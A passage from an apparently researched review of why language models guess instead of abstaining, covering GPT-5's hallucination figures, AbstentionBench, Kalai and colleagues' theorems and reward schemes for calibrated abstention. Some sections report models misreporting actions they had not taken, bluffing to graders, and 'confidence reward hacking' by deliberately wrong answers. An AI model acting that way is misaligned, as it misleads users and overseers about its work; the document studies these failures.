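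An outside test showed much less change. The company Vectara measured a "grounded" hallucination rate of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. This kind of test checks whether a model stays faithful to a text it is given, so the model needs little knowledge of its own and rarely has to decide whether to decline.

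### The mini comparison

SimpleQA without browsing gives the best view of abstention, since every question ends up right, wrong or declined. On it gpt-5-thinking improved only slightly. Its errors fell from o3's 46% to 40%, while its accuracy rose from 54% to 55%, so nearly all the avoided errors became abstentions. The fall is hardly bigger than the gap between OpenAI's own two figures for o3, which it had put at 51% in April. (OpenAI explained that its comparisons use the latest version of each live model.)

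The error rate on these questions fell by about an eighth, which is too little to explain a 65% fall in errors in ChatGPT conversations. Most of that improvement must have come from something SimpleQA doesn't test, such as better use of search results or more care in long replies.

The smaller models showed a different pattern. Errors fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI's September post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gives the missing abstention rates, 1% for the older model and 52% for the newer one.

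| Measure | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, among questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, among questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, among questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Points per 100 questions with L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

(The last four rows are calculated from the first three.)

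Under binary grading o4-mini wins by two points. To find the penalty at which the ranking reverses, set the two scores equal:

22 − 26L = 24 − 75L,

which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. Any larger penalty favors the newer model. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 4%, so a user would have to value a correct answer about 25 times as much as avoiding an error to prefer o4-mini. Because OpenAI rounded the percentages, the true break-even penalty could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, but it is tiny in any case.

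This is much better than declining questions at random. If o4-mini had done that until it attempted only 48 in 100, it would have got about 12 right and 36 wrong, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong. The new model may be fairly good at telling which questions to decline, or it may know more than o4-mini and have declined some questions it could have answered. Both may be partly true. OpenAI could have settled the matter by also testing the new model without letting it abstain.

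The newer model still answers too often for anyone who weighs errors and correct answers equally. With L = 1 it scores −4, while a model that declined every question would score 0. Oddly, the large model changed very little. gpt-5-thinking attempted about 95% of the questions and got more than two in five of those wrong. It declined far less often than the smaller model, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

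### A reward for admitting failure

OpenAI documented one reward related to abstention, in the system card's section on deception. It defined deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. OpenAI wrote that reinforcement learning can cause this because a model can earn a high reward by bluffing to a fallible grader, even when its own reasoning shows uncertainty. The company cited an investigation of a pre-release version of o3 by Neil Chowdhury and colleagues when describing that model's tendency to claim actions it had not taken.

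OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool that the model needed or made it return error codes. In a third group, the request lacked something essential, such as an image that the user asked about.

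The developer knows the right response in advance here, having made the task impossible. Labels for P(IK) or for R-Tuning, by contrast, depend on what the particular model knows. The incentive is different too. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct solution or a justified admission earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. If the model puts the chance that a task is impossible at q, and its chance of solving a possible one at p, it should admit defeat only when

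q > (1 − q)p.

When q is zero, admitting defeat is never the better choice, however small p is. On its own, such a reward teaches a model to recognize impossible tasks, but the model would still guess a minor politician's birthday. OpenAI did not publish the reward values or the proportion of impossible tasks, so the real incentive may have been broader.

The results were large where the test resembled the training.

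| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Chart questions with the images removed | Deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Impossible coding tasks | Deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Unanswerable questions declined | 44% | 53% |

In the coding tests, gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' reasoning in a representative sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, which flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. However, the first three rows of the table come from the same kinds of situation that OpenAI had built for training. OpenAI also gave no figure for how often the model now gives up on tasks it could have completed.

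### AbstentionBench and the effect of training models to reason

AbstentionBench is the more independent test, since researchers at Meta built it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, reviewed 82 existing datasets and ended up with 20, including three that they modified themselves, with more than 35,000 questions altogether. A model should abstain if a question:

- has no known answer;
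- rests on a false premise;
- concerns events after the model's training;
- depends on personal opinion;
- lacks essential context;
- leaves the user's intention unclear.

One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. Only the questions about recent events depend much on what a particular model has learned. Nobody could answer most of the others as written, so a model can do well on the benchmark by detecting flawed questions, even if it has little ability to identify the limits of its own knowledge.

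The main measure is recall, which is how often a model abstains when a question calls for it. Asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise counts as abstaining. A small Llama model judges the replies, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unanswerable questions to nearly zero on a medical set, and larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

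Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. Training to reason had reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training targets. When the researchers deleted information needed to solve a school mathematics problem, the reasoning models often invented it. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems but no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones. More reasoning had a mixed effect on OpenAI's o1.

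The researchers also compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences mostly improved abstention, except when context was missing. The last stage, reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, made abstention worse. The researchers suspected that rewarding correct answers pushes models toward definite ones. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for deception in o3.

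The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. A follow-up study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), likewise found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. If so, models already have the signal they need to abstain, and developers mainly have to reward them for using it.

OpenAI's reward for admitting failure seems to have taught the model to abstain only to a limited extent outside its training settings. On AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. OpenAI published only recall for this test, which a model could raise by refusing more questions of every kind. This is less of a concern because the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested rarely abstained when they shouldn't have.

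### Citations and people

None of the system card's 17 references is a study of calibration. One of them, AbstentionBench, discusses work by Kadavath, Lin, Tian and their respective colleagues, but OpenAI used it as a test and did not give it as a reason for the reward. As far as the published record shows, OpenAI rewarded admitting failure because of problems that it and others had seen in o3. The reward's design also shows no sign of borrowing from the self-knowledge studies, since it doesn't require an estimate of what a model knows.

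OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained GPT-5 to make fewer factual errors. It wrote in the system card that it had trained the models to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on their own knowledge, and told developers that GPT-5 "has been trained to be more self-aware of its own limitations". That phrase could describe labels made from sampled answers, a penalty for errors or an extension of the impossible tasks. OpenAI had also been secretive about earlier models. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored the company 0 on disclosing how it acquires training data, quoting a passage from the o3 and o4-mini card that reappears almost word for word in the GPT-5 card.

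The connection through people is stronger. OpenAI credited Eric Mitchell, the second author of *Just Ask for Calibration*, as a contributor both at GPT-5's launch and on its September post about hallucinations. The launch list also includes a Steph Lin, who may be the Stephanie Lin who taught GPT-3 to state its confidence. So at least one person who had studied how well assistants report their confidence worked on GPT-5. But the launch list has hundreds of names and no roles, and the September post credits Mitchell only as a contributor to the announcement, so neither shows that he worked on the factual training.

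## The argument that accuracy grading rewards guessing

A month after the release of GPT-5, the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offered an explanation of why language models still guess. Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI wrote it with Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They had submitted the work to *Nature* on 1 July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and posted the preprint on 4 September. OpenAI summarized it the next day in a post with the same title, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

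They argue that pretraining produces models that state falsehoods, even if the training text contains none. They say later training could remove most of these falsehoods, but developers judge their models by tests on which a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". The preprint opens with an example in which the open model DeepSeek-V3, asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

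### Judging a text and producing one

The proof for pretraining starts from a finite set of plausible texts, each either valid or containing an error. The training data are a sample from a source that never produces errors. Kalai and colleagues then use the model as a judge of validity. They imagine a quiz in which half the texts come from the source and half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a text if the model would produce it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Their theorem links the model's mistakes when it writes to its mistakes when it judges:

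error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgment rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

- The error rate is the probability that a text produced by the model contains an error.
- The misjudgment rate is the share of the quiz that the judge gets wrong. Flipping a coin would give one half.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually small, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
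- δ is the difference between how often the model and the source produce texts above the threshold.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the quiz. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model produces any error the judge accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the quiz. The judge can also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected ones make up 30% of what the source produces, and so 15% of the quiz. If δ is zero, the model also produces texts below the threshold 30% of the time. The valid texts among these have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, which is small, so nearly all of that 30% must be errors.

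To illustrate the bound, suppose a user asks for the birthday of someone the training data never mention, and the source always answers such questions with a date. A model with no information about the birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the quiz wrong. The two valid replies are the right date and "I don't know". With δ at zero, the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

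### Facts that appear once

Nobody can list the birthdays missing from the training data, but a developer could in principle count those that appear exactly once. Alan Turing found that the share of observations in a sample that occur only once estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will be of a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen yet.

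Kalai and Vempala applied this to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). That paper covered neither questions nor abstention, and the new proof adds both. It concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The proof relies on training being unable to depend on answers missing from the data. We can therefore treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, so the judge can do no better on them than a coin flip.

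Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives a lower minimum. With δ at zero, it is 18.0% for 100 million training examples and only 7.7% for one million. Their supplement also describes a simple program whose error rate is close to the minimum. It memorizes every birthday in the data. For anyone else, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random. With 100 million examples and the same 20%, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

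These percentages apply when questions come up as often as they do in the source. Users who ask mainly about obscure people would see more errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirm the predicted relationship.

Invented references fit the pattern less well. Authors publicize their work, so most publications appear in the training data several times, yet models are notorious for making up references. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give a similar explanation for errors in counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts reliably. A poor model is a plausible cause in both cases, but it could explain almost any error, so these examples are a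 much weaker test of the theory than the count of facts seen once.

### Why a model that never hallucinates is "poorly calibrated"

The term δ measures a kind of calibration based on the probability of whole texts, not the model's stated confidence in an answer. An auditor could estimate δ by collecting texts from the source and from the model, then comparing the share of each that lies above the threshold.

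Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose a developer multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s and rescales so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the pretraining loss changes at the rate

(model's share above the threshold) − (source's share above the threshold),

and the size of this difference is δ. If δ were not zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so a well-trained model should already have made the adjustment. This is a weak requirement. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet it without knowing anything about language.

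A model that answers every birthday question with "I don't know" makes no errors. But it puts all its probability on a reply that never appears in the source from the earlier example, so δ is 1 and the bound drops below zero. If 10% of the source's replies were "I don't know", δ would still be 0.9. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that models which don't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. Such a model has to say "I don't know" far more often than that reply appears in its training text. Its stated confidence in its answers could still be well calibrated in the usual sense.

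The same reasoning shows why adding abstentions to the training text would not solve the problem. A base model with a small δ learns how often people say "I don't know", which has little to do with what the model itself has failed to learn. The researchers don't conclude that hallucination is inevitable, however. The preprint notes that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to any other question and never hallucinate.

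The preprint reproduces OpenAI's two calibration plots for GPT-4 as evidence that base models are calibrated and post-trained ones may not be. The plots are good evidence that base models are calibrated, because the whole reply in a multiple-choice test is a single letter, so the probability of the text equals the confidence in the answer. But GPT-4 could not answer "I don't know" on those questions, so the calibration it lost in post-training was not the kind a model has to give up to abstain.

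### Why abstaining never pays under binary grading

For post-training, Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, whatever the model believes. Suppose a question has n possible answers, not counting ways of declining. At least one is right, so their probabilities of being right add up to at least 1. The most likely answer therefore has a probability of at least 1/n, and giving it earns at least 1/n of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. In the example from OpenAI's post, a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

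The proof assumes that some answer other than abstaining is right, so it doesn't cover questions built on a false premise, where tests such as AbstentionBench count declining as correct. It also describes the best way to take a test, and a model behaves that way only if something in its development pushes it to. The researchers say test scores provide that push, because developers use them to choose data and training methods and to decide which model to release. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

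### Ten benchmarks and their credit for "I don't know"

To find out how common binary grading is, the researchers examined four public leaderboards in June 2025. Two, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks, and the other two each cover a single benchmark. Together they cover ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
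| GPQA | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions across many subjects | None |
| IFEval | Follow checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas | None |
| Omni-MATH | Solve olympiad mathematics problems | None |
| WildBench | Reply to real users' requests | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Complete 23 hard tasks from BIG Bench | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems in a competition set | None |
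| MuSR | Reason through problems in several steps | None |
| SWE-bench | Fix reported faults in software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in dozens of fields | None |

Even WildBench may favor guessing, because an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fluent reply with a false claim. A language model grades each reply from 1 to 10 and is instructed to give 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as hallucinations.

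Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers picked the leaderboards themselves. They acknowledge that the wider HELM collection includes tests that credit "I don't know", such as one on social bias where that is often the correct answer. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which was above 70% for most models. But it ranks models by accuracy, and OpenAI's post argues that the main scores are what matter. If hundreds of popular tests reward guessing, another hallucination test will have little effect on which models developers build.

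### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors would remove the reward for blind guesses, but everyone would first have to agree on the size of the penalty. A model that always guesses scores best with no penalty, while a very cautious model scores best with a penalty of nine points. If the test doesn't specify the penalty, no single model can be best in both cases unless it knows every answer. Kalai and colleagues also note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, ranks a right answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but doesn't specify by how much. Schulman had described how rewards based on rankings also omit the size of these differences.

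The preprint proposes writing a confidence target into each question. The instructions say that the model should answer only if its confidence is above t, that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and that "I don't know" scores zero. The preprint misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, which is the figure in the *Nature* article. The preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated target. Testers can check for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several targets, without asking the model for a percentage.

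The *Nature* article uses the broader term "open rubric". The instructions in its experiment offered partial credit for abstaining instead of the equivalent penalty for wrong answers, because the researchers considered partial credit easier to understand. The preprint acknowledges that Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues had put explicit penalties into prompts earlier in 2025. It adds the proposal to do this in the popular benchmarks, so that SWE-bench prompts, for instance, would state the penalty for a faulty patch.

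An open rubric also allows a fairer test of knowledge. In the closed setting, GPT-5 mini declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions and got 16.0% right, behind the older o4-mini at 20.6%. When both models were told in the question to make their best guess, GPT-5 mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. These results suggest that GPT-5 mini had declined questions it was less likely to get right, which OpenAI's earlier figures had left open. Its extra answers were right only about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for those it had given without being told to guess.

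### The experiment with four models

The main experiment in *Nature* asks whether a developer would gain or lose by adopting a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran the queries in February 2026 with default settings, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. (The instructions that accompany the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 in place of GPT-5.)

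The method checks consistency by having the model answer the same question twice, independently. The model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer; otherwise it returns "I don't know".

Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it, where L is again the penalty for an error.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
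|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.43 / 0.52 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.05 / 0.28 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.02 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy grading, shown in the first column, the check lowers every model's score, so a developer competing on accuracy has a reason to leave it out. Yet the check removes many errors. For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) fell from 44% to 14%, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

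The second column shows that a one-point penalty is enough to reverse the incentive, even if the model isn't told about it. A smaller penalty would also work, since dividing the right answers lost by the errors avoided gives a break-even penalty of about 0.2 for GPT-5, 0.3 for Claude, 0.4 for Grok and 0.5 for Gemini. A hidden penalty can be applied to existing answers, and the researchers did this by collecting one set of closed-rubric answers and rescoring it at each penalty. If the only aim were to make the check worthwhile, a leaderboard could simply subtract points for errors.

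### What the open rubric adds

The first benefit of the open rubric is that the check no longer lowers accuracy when errors carry no penalty (L = 0). In that case the model is instructed to guess, so the researchers replaced the procedure. The model still writes two answers, but a different prompt has it pick the better one, and the system never abstains. The gains of one or two points in the third column therefore come from choosing between two guesses. They show that a system given the scoring rule can adapt to it, but they don't test whether abstention helps accuracy.

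A second benefit, which doesn't depend on the check, is that cautious models stop losing points for their caution when the test is only about knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions in the closed setting, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was free to guess. When the penalty was one point, telling the models about it raised all four scores. Grok 4 gained the most, rising from 0.02 to 0.22. Once the check was in place, however, stating the penalty added only two to five points per hundred questions, so most of what the check achieves is available without an open rubric.

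Open rubrics also show whether a model can adjust to the penalty. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but still not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A hidden penalty would also produce low scores, but those could mean either that a model had misjudged its own knowledge or that it had assumed wrong answers carried no penalty.

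The experiment compared the scores of finished systems and did not train any models, so it shows only what a leaderboard would reward under the new rules. It did not test whether developers would respond, or whether training on such scores would produce a model that abstains well.

### Which studies support which part of the argument

The *Nature* article cites the GPT-4 report and Kadavath and colleagues to support the premise that δ is small in practice. It also supports the premise with the argument from the pretraining loss and a formal result that minimizing such losses leads to calibration. Without the two studies, the theorem would still hold, but the case for a small δ would be purely theoretical.

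The article cites two sources for error penalties, Chow and the 2021 paper on selective prediction. The preprint cited neither. The precedents it gave were exams with negative marking, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and a survey of hallucination research. The later citation of Chow acknowledges a precedent, but it is weak evidence that his paper gave the researchers the idea.

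The article also uses the work of Kadavath and colleagues differently from the preprint. The preprint mentions it only among related work, for showing that a model's replies and internal activity carry signals about its accuracy. The article adds two uses, for the calibration premise and for consistency checks. The consistency check resembles their experiment in which a model saw five of its own answers before judging one. This is the closest the self-knowledge research comes to the practical part of the article, although the researchers who chose the check say they did so for its simplicity.

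The overlap in people is more direct. Kalai had co-written a self-knowledge study, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), which both versions cite. Both also acknowledge discussions with Eric Mitchell, who had studied the confidence that assistants state. This overlap meets the second grade of evidence for a link between the self-knowledge studies and the call for new grading, but the evidence doesn't extend to OpenAI's training.

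### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues concede that users almost never state a confidence threshold, and say that closed rubrics, which hide the scoring from the model, are closer to real use. In their results, with a penalty of one point, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when it knew of the penalty and 0.05 when it didn't, so it could be more careful than it was by default. A developer could train a model to follow stated thresholds without changing how it behaves when none is stated. The researchers suggest that closed tests could also help if their hidden scores reflected the stakes of each question, because the tests would then measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. They admit that harms are hard to assess.

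People may also dislike being told "I don't know". With the consistency check, GPT-5 declined 44% of SimpleQA questions. These questions are unusually hard, but a product that declined even a fraction as often might lose users to a more confident rival. The researchers partly answer this concern by noting that a model can be honest without declining. It can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user means, or mark a guess as a guess. But the proposed scoring doesn't distinguish these replies, and the researchers call its three categories deliberately simple. Neither the article nor OpenAI's post gives evidence of how much abstention users would accept. If people do prefer a confident answer, developers would have a commercial reason to reward guessing even if every leaderboard stopped doing so.

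A third concern is that the consistency check at least doubles the computing required, because it needs two answers and a judgment for every question. The whole experiment, with four models and several thresholds, cost $2,778.56. OpenAI argues in its post that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, and that a small model which knows no Māori can easily abstain. Abstaining is easy in that example because the model knows nothing of the subject, but deciding which of a hundred half-remembered facts to trust is harder. The kind of calibration that the paper proves to need little computation is also the wrong kind for deciding when to abstain, because the program that memorizes birthdays has a δ of zero and still invents dates for people outside its training data. A better reply is that a developer could train the model to abstain without the check and do most of the extra computing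 once.

The most basic objection is that incentives may not be the main cause. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model can only guess, so incentives can change the style of its output but not the need to produce it. This is true in the sense that "I don't know" is also generated text, but that doesn't mean a model cannot withhold an answer. GPT-5 mini declined 63% of questions under one instruction and 1.5% under another, and it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

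Other evidence suggests that benchmarks are only part of the explanation. If Schulman was right, models learn to guess even without leaderboards, both from fine-tuning on facts they don't know and from raters who prefer confident replies. Developers also respond differently to the same leaderboards. In the closed setting, Grok 4 declined about 4% of SimpleQA questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tülu 3 abstained less when its developers began rewarding checkable answers. This supports the incentive account more directly than anything in the *Nature* article, but it involved a training reward, not a public test.

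In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them empirically. He tried to separate them by asking twelve versions of open models, from different stages of training, 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some questions had a well-known source, some an obscure one, and some none. Post-trained models invented citations at a rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for base models. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but lowered it in the three base models.

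That pattern fits a reward for replies that look well sourced, which is a different incentive from accuracy grading. But Naboulsi also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase invention most where the temptation was greatest, and it did not. He notes that instruction-following could explain the results, since a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations when asked. His verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", and he says proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

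## Reinforcement learning that pays for abstention or accurate confidence

Since 2025, researchers have run the kind of experiment that Naboulsi called for, using open models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. If Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives, a model should guess less often when training gives guesses a lower reward.

### What a reward for correctness does to refusal

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) of the University of Southern California trained four models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions, with a prompt that told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Some were mathematics problems missing an essential condition, and others were factual questions,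 such as where all aliens are located.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less, and most ended close to zero. None of the models had declined often before the training.

The researchers then repeated the training, but had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite a tenth of the problems to make them unsolvable. On these, only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now declined 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of the unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a set of 40 competition problems. The smallest model learned almost nothing from this mixture and needed one with 30% unanswerable problems.

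This is good evidence that refusal follows the reward, but it is little evidence about self-knowledge. As with GPT-5's reward for admitting failure, the model gets no reward for declining an answerable question that is too hard for it. A model that had started to decline all factual questions would also have reached the 99% figure, because every question in that factual set is unanswerable and all the answerable tests were mathematical.

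### Paying for accurate confidence

One way to change the incentive is to have the model state its confidence with every answer and score the two together. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. With stated confidence c, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². *Rewarding Doubt*, by David Bani-Harouni and colleagues, uses the logarithmic score instead, which is ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It clips extreme confidence values because a wrong answer given with 100% confidence would otherwise incur an infinite penalty.

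Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The table gives the average reward for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Correctness only | RLCR | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 | −0.61 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.45 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.41 | −1.39 |

Honesty wins under both scores. For RLCR the general formula, when the answer has probability p of being right, is

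average reward = p² − (c − p)².

The second term is the penalty for misreporting. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer it rates most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic score lacks that second property. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence near zero scores close to zero, which is better than −0.61. Tan and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore and the Singapore research agency A*STAR, call this confidence reward hacking. In July 2026 they compared reward functions and found that it happens. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the logarithmic score or the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on all four of their datasets. They trained answers and confidence together, but they describe Rewarding Doubt as treating accuracy as secondary, so their experiment does not test that method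 as its inventors used it.

Adding a reward for correctness does not always remove the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If the Brier penalty is twice as large as in RLCR, an honest model with probability p of being correct receives an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets a higher reward, 0. The researchers tried this on a version of HotpotQA, a reading test, with some of the source texts removed. The reward roughly halved accuracy on the hardest questions, from 21% to 10%, but lowered it only from 63% to 53% on the easiest. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Accuracy fell to zero on one of the two mathematics sets but hardly changed on the other, so models do not always learn to exploit such a reward. RLCR's own reward kept accuracy close to that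 of ordinary training in most tests.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more or less severely than RLCR does. The trained models mostly erred in the intended direction, and those trained only for correctness were the most overconfident. Developers can therefore use such a reward to choose the direction of the remaining error as well as its size.

### Paying for "I don't know"

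The other kind of reward scores each outcome without asking the model to state its confidence. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, which puts the threshold for answering at 50%. Gao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, compared this reward with binary grading on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using the same algorithm and the same training questions from Natural Questions. Each cell in the middle columns gives the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers. The last column uses these percentages to calculate the error penalty at which the two models would score the same.

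| Test | Binary reward | TruthRL's reward | Break-even L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 0.9 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 0.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 | 1.4 |

This comes close to the experiment needed to test the incentive explanation. The model declined 6% of Natural Questions before training and none after training with binary grading. When it was trained with a one-point penalty instead, it declined more than half, but it also gave well over a third fewer correct answers than the binary-trained model. Even when both are scored with that penalty, it does only slightly better than the binary-trained model on two of the tests and worse on the science questions.

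Still, on Natural Questions it left the model with more right answers and fewer wrong ones than R-Tuning had.

Gao and colleagues designed their method, KARL, to keep more of the correct answers. Abstaining earns a point if none of the other replies the model samples for the same question is correct, and loses a point, as an error does, if any of them is. KARL thus reapplies Yang and colleagues' lenient labelling rule throughout training instead of applying it once beforehand. On Natural Questions, the trained model answered 42.7% of questions correctly, declined 40.6% and got 16.7% wrong.

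In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), also at the University of Southern California, varied the reward for abstaining. They trained a 2-billion-parameter IBM Granite model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the expected reward for answering was 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. If abstaining earned r, answering had the higher expected reward only when p was above (1 + r)/2. The cells again show the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers.

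| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

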